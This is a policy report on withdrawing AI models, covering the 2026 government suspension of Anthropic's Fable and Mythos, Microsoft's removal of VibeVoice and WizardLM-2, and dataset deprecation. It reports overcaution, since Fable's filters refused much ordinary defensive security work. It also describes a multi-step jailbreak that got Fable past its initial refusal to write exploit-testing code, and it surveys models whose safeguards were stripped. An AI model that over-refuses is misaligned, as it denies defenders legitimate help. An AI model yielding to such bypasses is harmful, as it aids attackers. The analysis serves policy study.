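Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so officials had reason to take its warning seriously. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials. On Friday 12 June the government spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to a source at the company, officials called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat without giving details.

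The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use Fable.

The order did not forbid US citizens to use the models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A company can block a country based on where a connection comes from, but this method cannot distinguish an American in Chicago from a Canadian in the same office. Businesses also reach Claude through their own software, and Anthropic may not know which employee made a request. A restriction limited to certain countries, or one that allowed time for identity checks, might have let many users keep access.

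Anthropic's other models kept working, so customers could switch. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that some might not realise they needed to switch, because their software automatically adopted the newest model. Others would have to check whether the replacement met their promises to clients about data and testing. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable. It had been available to the public for only three days, which probably limited the disruption.

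### Disagreement over the jailbreak

The government argued that Anthropic left it no choice. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that, according to Sacks, Amodei refused and the administration acted reluctantly. Officials also told Axios that they saw no need for similar controls on other models because none on the market had reached Mythos's level.

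Chinese access was another concern. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* points out that China could try to copy the model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Semafor also reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks.

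In Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem, and said it had earlier cut off a global telecoms company's access to Mythos without any threat of export controls. Anthropic did not withdraw Fable when officials first asked, but the interested parties disagree about whether it also refused to repair the fault.

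The technique is better documented. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* carries a description by Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who read the research after Anthropic shared it with her. The researchers gave batches of open-source code with known flaws to Fable 5, Mythos and Claude Opus and asked for a security review. Fable refused at first, but the researchers then used a manual process with several steps to get it to write scripts for testing whether a repair worked. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

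Moussouris did not regard this as a bypass, because defenders find, repair and test flaws this way every day. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. The jailbreak would therefore probably score zero on the CJS severity scale Anthropic later drafted.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but many outside specialists agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter urging the government to reverse its decision, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) counted nearly 150 signatures from security leaders. The signatories considered Mythos-class models very good, but not unique, at finding and exploiting flaws. They also thought it odd to single out Fable, whose filters refused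 so much ordinary defensive work that security staff had joked about them on launch day.

There is a reasonable case for the government's caution. The comparison with other models covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and on Thursday night officials could not rule out that the same technique would unlock Mythos's stronger abilities. Anthropic later tested this and found that it did not. That uncertainty justifies a short pause for testing, but it is a weaker justification for controls that lasted 18 days.

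Anthropic also objected to the standard, arguing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything new. Since no safeguard yet stops every jailbreak, Anthropic had tried to keep most of them narrow and make broad ones difficult to find, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to detect both. Testers from the US and UK governments, private organisations and Anthropic had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

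The company accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model through a transparent process set out in law. Senator Mark Warner, who favours closer scrutiny of AI, likewise thought that export restrictions on the most advanced models might sometimes be right, but questioned whether hostility to Anthropic had influenced this one. The Defense Department had already declared the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected.

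Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, worried that developers may tell the government less about new models if disclosing a model can lead to its removal. A source close to Anthropic said the company had informed officials several times about the planned release of Fable and that they had not objected.

### Partial return, repair and retest

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the permission covered foreign employees of both the listed organisations and Anthropic, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Glasswing had about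 200 members at the time.

The version with fewer safeguards came back before the one with more. This order makes sense if the main concern is who uses the model, because the government could examine each organisation on a short list, while anybody could open a Fable account. The foreign members of Glasswing still had to wait, however trustworthy they were.

Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks any it classifies as dangerous. Its classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones that could serve attack or defence. They also block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only these requests past the classifiers does little damage, because they were unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic judged that Amazon's technique fell in or near this margin.

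The new classifier blocks that technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. When it does, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the answer may lack the detail an attacker would need. The figure applies to one known technique and does not measure how well the classifier would block new ones. Anthropic therefore invited outside researchers to submit new jailbreaks through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws, and set up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

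The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers found both extraordinarily strong. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, so a favourable opinion of the old safeguards is awkward for the government's case. Only Anthropic's account of that opinion is public.

The repair made Fable less useful because the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often. When attacks are rare, even a filter with a low error rate can interrupt far more harmless requests than attacks. If, hypothetically, 100 requests in a million used the technique, a filter that stopped 99 of them but wrongly flagged half a per cent of the rest would interrupt about 5,000 harmless requests, or roughly 50 for every attack it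 stopped.

In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that these errors hurt defenders more than attackers. A small organisation that cannot qualify for Mythos now has to use a weaker model for help with its defences, while attackers can turn to foreign or open-weight models without such filters. She compares this with the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, so software companies shipped weaker encryption and criminals could steal data more easily. Her argument depends on other models being nearly as good as Fable at finding flaws. If Fable were far ahead, filtering it would deny attackers a capability they could not get elsewhere.

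It is hard to say how much the filter contributed to the lifting of the controls on 30 June, because Anthropic made other concessions. It promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to DW, Lutnick wrote in his letter that one reason for the decision was Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason to end the dispute quickly.

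OpenAI had decided for itself when GPT-4o was fit to use again. Anthropic had a repair but needed someone else to accept it, and the government had published no standard for it.

### Closing one channel

A firm can also close only the form of access that is causing problems and leave the model otherwise available. In November 2022, Meta quickly closed the public demo of its Galactica model after visitors found that it produced convincing but false scientific text, including references to papers that did not exist. Meta left the model available to researchers who wanted to study it.

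Google did something similar with Gemma, its family of small open-weight models. In October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented news stories about her, which she called defamation. On 31 October Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. Its users have to declare that they are developers, but Google had seen reports of other people asking Gemma factual questions there. VentureBeat notes that Gemma remained available through the API.

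Each closure made people less likely to come across a false answer and believe it, because those who write software to reach a model usually know that it can be wrong. The model itself did not become more accurate. This helps with harm from confusion but does much less against deliberate misuse, because a fraudster will switch to another way of reaching the model.

Blackburn wanted companies to shut such models down until they could control them. Developers objected to shutdowns, because even a partial closure can interrupt their work. Google did not tell VentureBeat whether it had saved existing AI Studio projects that used Gemma.

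### US export controls

Governments can now force some of these decisions. The order against Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. The department had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

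*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown sees a factual basis for that concern but knows of no precedent for applying the regulation to all foreigners.

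The harder legal question is whether using a hosted model from abroad involves an export. When a person in Paris sends a prompt to a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's computers and the person receives only an answer. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

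Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things the government might be controlling. The weights fit export law best, but controlling them would hardly affect ordinary users, who never receive them. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including some of those needed to repair the fault. If the government instead treated dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, as controlled technology, it could justify a ban on all foreign use only by showing that Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers. The third reading, that any access is controlled, is the broadest and has the least support in earlier practice.

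A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the consultation process required by the 2018 law (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Such questions take time to settle, but a company that receives an order has to comply within hours.

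### Voluntary review and GPT-5.6 Sol

Ten days before the order, on 2 June, President Donald Trump had signed a much milder measure, the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and may choose those partners together with the government. The executive order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

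OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 Sol was an early example of how a voluntary review could work. On 26 June the company announced the model but, at the administration's request, offered it only to a small group of partners. The administration approved the partners, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. OpenAI said that Sol was better at helping people find and repair flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it had not crossed the company's own risk threshold. The company accepted the limit as a temporary step but objected to making such a process permanent. It released Sol to the public on 9 July.

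OpenAI was legally free to decline, but Anthropic's models had gone offline two weeks earlier. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests that developers probably comply because resisting would harm them more than complying. De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable, but objects to the lack of published criteria for choosing the models or their first users.

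On 4 August the administration showed a draft of its AI model evaluation framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish the text. It still had not published it by 13 October, and Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

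Some secrecy is defensible, because publishing the test could reveal which attacks the government fears most. De Mooy proposes keeping the test secret and publishing the threshold, much as US export rules once specified which encryption key lengths needed a licence. A developer could then work out in advance whether its model was likely to need a review.

### The EU AI Act

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the classified American threshold with the European Union's powers, which are set out in a published law. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can demand documents about a general-purpose model and evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission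 can fine a provider that fails to comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

An order under the Act would probably be easier to confine than the one against Fable. It would concern the EU market, and a host can check a customer's location more easily than their nationality. The host could therefore switch a model off in the EU and keep serving other regions. Article 93 does not mention destroying the provider's own copy, a remedy that US regulators have imposed in some privacy cases.

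## Removing code and weights from public view

A developer can take down a model's published files from the pages it controls. Microsoft did this with the language model WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and with the speech model VibeVoice in September 2025. Other people quickly reposted copies of both. The two cases differ mainly in what Microsoft removed and how it explained the decision.

### What VibeVoice could do

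VibeVoice turns a written script into a spoken conversation, such as a podcast. According to the *VibeVoice Technical Report* (2025), it can generate up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers. The user supplies a sample recording for each speaker, and the model reads the lines in those voices.

Long recordings are difficult to generate because sound contains so much data. One second of the model's audio holds 24,000 measurements, which VibeVoice compresses into 7.5 frames. A 90-minute conversation then needs about 40,500 frames, few enough for a language model to process in one pass. The language model follows the script and the turn-taking, and another component adds the fine detail of the sound.

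Microsoft's research arm published VibeVoice on 25 August 2025 and added the weights of a larger version the next day. The smaller version, VibeVoice-1.5B, can generate longer speech, while VibeVoice-Large (also called 7B) is limited to about 45 minutes but gives steadier results.

The developers knew that criminals might want such a model. Their original model card, which describes the model to its users, survives on a re-uploaded *VibeVoice* page. It limits the model to research and prohibits imitating a real person without explicit, recorded consent, passing off generated audio as genuine, and changing a voice during a live phone or video call. It also lists the safeguards. Every audio file carries a spoken disclaimer, such as "This segment was generated by AI", and an inaudible watermark that lets outsiders check whether VibeVoice produced it. Microsoft also logged requests in scrambled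 form to look for patterns of abuse.

These safeguards protect a demo much better than a download. Anyone with an audio editor can cut a spoken sentence out of a recording, and Microsoft could log only the requests that reached its own servers. The logging cannot be built into the weights, although AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a mirror of the model, describes all the safeguards that way. The watermark is harder to notice and so harder to remove, but it helps only if a victim or investigator thinks to check for it.

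Microsoft's choice of licence made control harder still. The MIT licence is a short standard text that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the material. The model card described the forbidden uses as unlicensed, but the standard MIT text contains no such limits. However a court might resolve that conflict, people were free to copy and share the files. The team also promised on the card to add "appropriate mitigations" if it learned of undesired behaviour, but did not mention removing the model.

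### Two versions of the notice

Microsoft deleted VibeVoice's GitHub repository and took the Large weights off Hugging Face on 4 September, ten days after the release. A programmer who made a backup logged the removal in *VibeVoice* (2025), a package description on the Python software index PyPI. Users worked out for themselves what had happened and opened discussions on Hugging Face with titles such as "The github repo is deleted". The next day Microsoft made the repository public again, without the code, and posted an explanation. AEmotion Studio dates the removal to 5 September, but 4 September is more likely because the programmer was writing on the day it happened.

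Microsoft wrote on its *VibeVoice* (2025) page that it had found people using the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated intent, and had therefore disabled the repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". An archived copy shows that this wording was still on the page in December 2025.

Microsoft later changed the ending of the 5 September 2025 entry on its *VibeVoice* (2025) page to "we have removed the VibeVoice-TTS code from this repository". (TTS stands for text-to-speech.) The entry kept its date, so someone who reads only this version will take it for the original announcement. The project's separate website still carried the earlier wording in May 2026, so for a time the company had two accounts of the same decision online.

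The earlier notice described something like a suspension and set a condition for restoring the code, whereas the later one describes a withdrawal with no such condition. Microsoft may have recognised that it could never meet the original condition while copies were in circulation. The out-of-scope uses on the model card also included harmless ones, such as producing background music or speech in French. VibeVoice sometimes added music without being asked, which its developers had called an easter egg. Taken literally, the notice required Microsoft to prevent this before restoring the code.

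Neither version describes the misuse or mentions a victim. The project's documentation, copied in *VibeVoice-TTS*, replaces the installation instructions with the words "Disabled due to widespread misuse." "Widespread" is a stronger claim than the "instances" of misuse in the notices, but the documentation gives no figures. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how much harm the release did, or whether the same people could have done it with another program. When VibeVoice came out, The Decoder's *Microsoft's VibeVoice is a new AI podcast model* pointed to Chatterbox, an open-source model from Resemble AI that could already generate expressive voices on a user's own computer.

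### What went and what stayed

Microsoft treated the parts of the release differently.

| Part | What Microsoft did | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code that generates speech | Removed it from GitHub | Still missing in April |
| VibeVoice-Large weights | Removed them from Hugging Face | Listed as "Disabled" |
| VibeVoice-1.5B weights | Left them up | Available in August |
| Demo | Closed it | Listed as "Disabled" |
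| Paper | Left it up | Published at a leading conference |

The April date comes from a copy of *VibeVoice-TTS* in Microsoft's repository, where installation was still disabled. In August, Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* page on Hugging Face still offered the smaller model's weights, about 5.4 gigabytes in size. A July copy of Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on the same site shows about 35,000 recent downloads of that model. Peng, Yu and colleagues published the research as *VibeVoice* (2026) at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the year after the withdrawal.

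The smaller model can also imitate a voice from a recording, and AEmotion Studio describes the Large version as only marginally better at keeping a voice consistent and natural. If voice imitation was the problem, leaving the smaller model's weights up was hard to justify. Microsoft may have thought the difference mattered, or that researchers needed at least one version, but it did not explain the choice in its notices.

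Removing the code made the remaining weights harder to use, much as withholding it had with DialoGPT. But users could quickly find the original code because other people had copied it before its removal.

The PyPI programmer had a copy about two days old and published it on the day of the deletion. A group called vibevoice-community (2025) created its own backup that day and has continued to develop the code. The Hugging Face user aoi-ot uploaded the Large weights, also on 4 September. By the time Microsoft explained the removal, people could get both the code and the Large weights elsewhere.

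The copies soon had features that the original lacked. Microsoft had planned to release example training code but had not. On 6 September the PyPI programmer announced that unofficial fine-tuning code was coming, and the community version now lets users adapt the model to a new language or voice. It also has a setting that turns off voice cloning, but a fraudster would leave cloning on.

By August 2026, working speech-generation code was available again, though not from Microsoft. The vibevoice account on Hugging Face offered the Large model in a form that works with the development version of Transformers, a standard library for running AI models, with instructions that included an example of voice cloning. Removing one file from GitHub now protects very little, because anyone who uses this library can run the model without that file.

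Microsoft continued to release other models under the VibeVoice name. In December 2025 it published VibeVoice-Realtime, which offers preset voices instead of imitating the voice in a recording the user supplies. In January 2026 it added a model that turns speech into text.

### WizardLM-2

Researchers at Microsoft released WizardLM-2 in mid-April 2024 and described it as one of the most capable open models of its kind. They deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face a few hours later because nobody had run the required toxicity test, which checks how readily a model produces abusive or hateful text.

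The team apologised on X on 16 April. In the post, quoted in Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024), the researchers said they had not released a model for months, were unfamiliar with the new release process and were now completing the test quickly. They promised to release the model again afterwards, according to Teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing*.

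Several people had already downloaded the model before Microsoft deleted it. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that they had re-uploaded it to the same two sites and that Microsoft declined to comment. Links to copies also appeared in the WizardLM channel on Discord.

Microsoft does not appear to have re-released WizardLM-2 or published the result of the test. With the result, people who had copies could have used the model with more confidence if it had passed, and would have known to add a filter if it had failed. Microsoft could have published the result even if it had decided for other reasons not to restore the files.

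The WizardLM team explained its mistake more clearly than Microsoft later explained the misuse of VibeVoice. It named the missing check and set a condition it could meet for releasing the model again. But the explanation was on social media, while the old GitHub and Hugging Face addresses led only to error messages, so a researcher who followed a link to the model a year later would not have learned why it was gone. Windows Report's *Microsoft's efforts to take down the unrefined WizardLM 2 go in vain* says the team also deleted its launch announcement.

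Some later removals are even harder to interpret. Microsoft released Mage-Flow, an image generator, on 22 July 2026, according to a copy of Microsoft's *Mage* repository, and later removed its weights from Hugging Face. The user M-vdBerg re-uploaded an unchanged copy as *Mage-Flow* but gave no reason for Microsoft's decision. SceneWorks' *Lens-Turbo* is a reconstruction of another image model that Microsoft had removed, also without a stated reason. Firms also remove files because of licensing disputes and technical faults, so these removals are not evidence of misuse.

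### A procedure for withdrawal

A firm could avoid most of these problems by preparing a withdrawal procedure before it releases a model. The procedure begins with an inventory, which for VibeVoice would have included the GitHub repository, two sets of weights on Hugging Face, the demo, the project website and a notebook for running the model on Google's computers. The inventory should also list the firm's internal copies and any outside versions staff can find, with a checksum for every file. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it identifies an exact copy even if somebody renames it. It does not identify a compressed or fine-tuned copy, because the contents have changed.

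The inventory should include components that belong to other companies. Lens-Turbo combined Microsoft's image-generating component with a text component from OpenAI and an image decoder from Black Forest Labs. The OpenAI and Black Forest Labs components remained public, so SceneWorks only needed to find a copy of Microsoft's component to reassemble the model.

The firm then decides what to do with each part. It can close the demo immediately, even before it finishes the inventory. It needs to decide on the weights and inference code together, since removing one without the other may inconvenience only honest users. The paper can usually stay public, because readers have already learned the method and other scientists need to be able to cite and criticise it. If the paper contains instructions for causing serious harm, the firm may have to ask the publisher to restrict that section.

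A useful public notice gives the kind of misuse or fault the firm found, how serious it was, which files the firm removed and the conditions for restoring them. The firm can leave out details that would help an imitator. The makers of Wren, the invented voice model, might promise to restore the weights if outside testers failed to imitate an unwilling speaker after a fixed number of attempts. They might also decide that no such test is possible with open weights and announce that the removal is permanent. Either answer is better than a condition nobody can meet. If the firm later changes its mind, it should add a new dated entry and leave the old one in place.

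The firm needs to contact people who built other models on the withdrawn one directly, because their versions may have the same fault. It can find some of them through GitHub, which lists a repository's public forks, and Hugging Face, which shows models whose makers have declared what they built on. The firm can ask them to stop distributing their versions or to keep a safeguard in place. It usually cannot contact everyone who only downloaded the files, unless it gated the download and collected addresses.

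A developer that released a model under a permissive licence can only ask others to take down their copies. AEmotion Studio says the MIT licence still applies to the copies of VibeVoice-Large, which is the usual understanding of such licences. Some hosts may cooperate anyway. M-vdBerg, for instance, offers to take down the copy of Mage-Flow if a rights holder asks.

The firm should also keep a page at every old address with the notice and a link to the paper. Microsoft did this for VibeVoice on GitHub after a day's delay. That was better than the removal of WizardLM-2, which left error messages at the old addresses. The page prevents confusion and makes it harder for others to pass off an altered copy as the official model.

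A firm should normally warn researchers several weeks before it removes the files, so that they can finish their experiments. If the model is dangerous, a warning would cause a rush to download it, so the firm should remove the files first and post the notice within the hour. Researchers partway through a study can apply for the firm's own copy, if it has one and is willing to share it.

### Records for withdrawn datasets

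Dataset researchers have dealt with the same problem for longer. In *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, Luccioni, Corry, Sridharan and colleagues (2022) examined datasets that people kept using after their makers withdrew them. One was MS-Celeb-1M, a set of about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people, which Microsoft quietly took offline in 2019.

To deprecate a dataset is to declare that people should no longer use it, whether or not the files disappear. The framework asks whoever does this to publish a record covering six matters:

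- the reasons, including the risks of continued use;
- how the deprecation will happen and how the maker will reduce its impact on users;
- how somebody can appeal against the decision;
- the timetable;
- what happens afterwards, including who may still have access and for what purpose;
- how conferences and journals will check that new papers do not rely on the dataset.

The researchers also proposed a central archive where people could look up whether a dataset had been changed or removed. This would help a student who receives a file from a colleague and never sees the original page.

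Microsoft's notices about VibeVoice cover only part of the list. They give a general reason and a date, but no route of appeal or arrangement for researchers who need the withdrawn files. The makers of 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did better in 2020. In a letter posted at the dataset's old web address, they explained that the collection contained offensive images and used derogatory words as labels, and that the pictures were too small and too numerous to check by hand. They said the dataset would not return and asked people to delete their copies.

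The framework needs two adjustments to suit models. A firm may have to skip the advance timetable, for the reason already given, and hear any appeal after the removal. It should also expect less from the publication checks. A conference can discourage scientists from using a withdrawn dataset because they want to publish there, but it has no such influence over a fraudster with a copy of a speech model. The record mainly helps honest users, who need to know whether to replace the model, repair it or keep using it.

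Appeals could matter more for models than the framework's origin suggests. Someone who has lost their voice may depend on a speech model that a firm has withdrawn because of fraud. On appeal, the firm might refuse them the weights but offer a hosted service, an option it would not have considered without a way for users to object.

### Destruction by order

Microsoft could remove VibeVoice from public view and keep its own copy. Full deletion has usually followed an order from a regulator. The best-known orders come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and some privacy laws.

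| Company and year | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | The photo-storage firm used customers' pictures to develop face recognition without proper consent, and kept pictures it had promised to delete | Pictures from closed accounts, facial data taken without consent, and models or algorithms developed from users' pictures |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Its weight-loss app Kurbo collected data from children under 13 without properly informing parents and getting their consent | The unlawfully collected data, and models or algorithms developed from it |
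| Rite Aid, 2023 | The pharmacy chain's face recognition system wrongly identified customers as likely shoplifters | Images connected with the system, and models or algorithms derived from them |

All three orders were settlements. WW also paid a $1.5 million penalty, and Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance.

The FTC made the companies destroy the models as well as the data because a company often no longer needs the original photographs once it has trained a model on them. If Everalbum had deleted only its customers' pictures, it could have kept selling a product that used the face recognition models trained on them.

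Each company had to confirm the destruction to the FTC in writing, and Everalbum and WW had to do so under penalty of perjury. Rite Aid also had to tell outside companies that had received the images to delete them and anything derived from them, and to demand written confirmation. The FTC can request further documents and interview staff to check that a company is complying.

A company's sworn statement that it has deleted every copy of a file is legal evidence, and it gives the company a strong reason to search properly. Its reliability depends on that search, and even an honest company may overlook a copy. An inspector can confirm that the file is missing from a particular server but cannot prove that no copy exists elsewhere.

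The orders dealt with unlawful data collection and harmful use by the company itself. The models were not open-weight, so destroying them could end most of their use. If a regulator had ordered Microsoft to destroy its own copies of VibeVoice in September 2025, the copies made by aoi-ot and others would have remained.

The orders against Everalbum and WW covered models developed "in whole or in part" from the data concerned. A company might therefore have to destroy a model fine-tuned from one of these models, even if it used only lawful data for the fine-tuning. To identify which models are covered, it needs records of the data and earlier weights that went into each one. A research group that has trained dozens of experimental versions without such records may not be able to sign the statement truthfully unless it destroys them all.

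## What survives a deletion, and what research loses

People quickly reposted VibeVoice and WizardLM-2 after Microsoft deleted them, but this does not show how many people use the copies. Some of the best evidence on use after deletion comes from datasets, which firms and universities have been withdrawing for longer than models.

### Two datasets after their retraction

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) follows two image datasets that their creators took offline in April 2019. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's set of photographs for training face recognition. DukeMTMC was video from Duke University's campus that researchers used to test software for tracking people from one camera to the next. Journalists and researchers had reported that companies involved in mass surveillance used both datasets, and that the people in them had not consented.

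The three researchers first listed the datasets and trained models that other people had derived from each collection. In December 2020 they gathered the papers that cited the original or one of its main derived versions, about 1,400 for each collection. They then read a fifth of these to see which data each paper had actually used.

| | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation from its makers | One apologised in the student newspaper for breaking the university's research rules | Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that "the research challenge is over" |
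| Old web address | Led to an error | Showed only filler text |
| Surviving copies of the original | The researchers found none | On Academic Torrents and the Internet Archive |
| Uses in the sampled papers from 2020 | 73 | 54 |
| Uses through a derived dataset or model | 72 | 43 |

Because the sample covered a fifth of the papers, these figures suggest about 365 uses of DukeMTMC and 270 of MS-Celeb-1M in a single year. Peng and colleagues consider their counts too low, since they could not find every derived version. But some of the research probably began before April 2019, so the figures overstate how many people knowingly ignored a retraction. They also don't show how many more papers would have used the data if it had stayed online.

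Duke's researchers removed the original files, but this made little difference because most people (63 of the 73 cases) were already using DukeMTMC-ReID, a cropped version for recognising the same person in different pictures, which remained available. With MS-Celeb-1M, 26 of the 54 uses involved a model already trained on the photographs, which researchers can download and use without having the photographs themselves.

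Neither retraction asked people to stop using the data, so the makers of derived versions had no warning to pass on. The Duke apology did not appear at the dataset's old address, where people would have looked for it. Peng and colleagues found five Reddit posts from people asking where they could still get one of the datasets. Two mentioned the privacy investigations.

The conditions of use often disappeared as well. Microsoft's licence limited MS-Celeb-1M to non-commercial research and prohibited anyone from passing on the data or anything derived from it. After Microsoft closed the website, the researchers could find the licence only in a web archive. They found 21 projects on GitHub that offered models trained on the photographs. Three repeated the non-commercial restriction, nine carried a licence that allows commercial use, and nine had no licence.

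By contrast, all four datasets derived from DukeMTMC kept its non-commercial restriction. Duke's licence let people share derived versions if they kept the same terms, which made it easy to comply. The numbers are small, but people seem more likely to preserve a condition if the licence tells them to pass it on than if it prohibits sharing altogether.

### The 2022 recount

*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (Chen, Yoshida and Takada, 2023) found only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M on 10 December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found. The paper concluded that fewer systems were using withdrawn datasets.

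However, the two teams searched in different ways. Chen and colleagues searched Google for the dataset's name and the word "GitHub", found 13 projects, and counted the four that were machine-learning systems using the data. Peng and colleagues searched by name for six kinds of face recognition model that people commonly trained on the photographs. A programmer may name a project after the model and mention the training data only briefly, if at all, so a search for "MS-Celeb-1M" can easily miss it. The difference in method could explain the whole drop, although some projects may well have closed between the two counts.

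Chen and colleagues also looked at popular image-recognition projects on GitHub. Of the 116 that named their datasets, six used withdrawn ones. That is a small share, but it excludes projects that didn't name their datasets.

Two years later, *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) still found no standard process for withdrawing a dataset, and reported that withdrawn datasets continued to appear in peer-reviewed papers. It recommends that hosting sites keep a permanent page for each withdrawn dataset. Conferences have begun to respond too. NeurIPS's *Deprecated datasets*, for example, refers researchers to the deprecation framework by Luccioni and colleagues.

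### Copies of models

Model copying can be more systematic. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) surveys models on Hugging Face whose safeguards have been removed. It identified 3,471 such models published between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 per original.

Only 24 per cent of the people who made the original models also repackaged models, and other accounts made the rest of the copies. The copies therefore remain when the maker of an original deletes it. Some are on other download sites, which Hugging Face does not control.

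The average of 2.4 is a poor forecast for any particular model. One maker's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each, so many others must have had few or none. People who want models without safeguards may also be unusually keen to preserve them, while an obscure research model might have no copies. The survey also counts copies in circulation, not how many remain after a removal.

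Three accounts made 52 per cent of the copies. One of these accounts had disappeared from Hugging Face by the time 10a Labs published its results, along with its 936 copies, 11 per cent of the total. The survey does not establish whether the owner or the site removed the account. Its disappearance suggests that a site could make many models harder to find by acting against a few accounts.

### What a removal can still achieve

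When a firm withdraws a model, it also stops maintaining it. Research code often breaks when the software it depends on changes, and users of an abandoned model then have to repair it or find somebody who will. This slows people down only if nobody else takes over the maintenance. A community group did so for VibeVoice.

Newcomers also lose the obvious place to find the model. Data from 10a Labs provide some indirect evidence that convenience matters. The number of applications built on the models it surveyed began to climb in mid-2025, when those models became easy to install, rather than during the later surge in the number of models. If people mostly use what is easy to get, making a model harder to get should reduce its use even though copies exist. This fits the view in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that removal hinders casual misusers more than determined ones.

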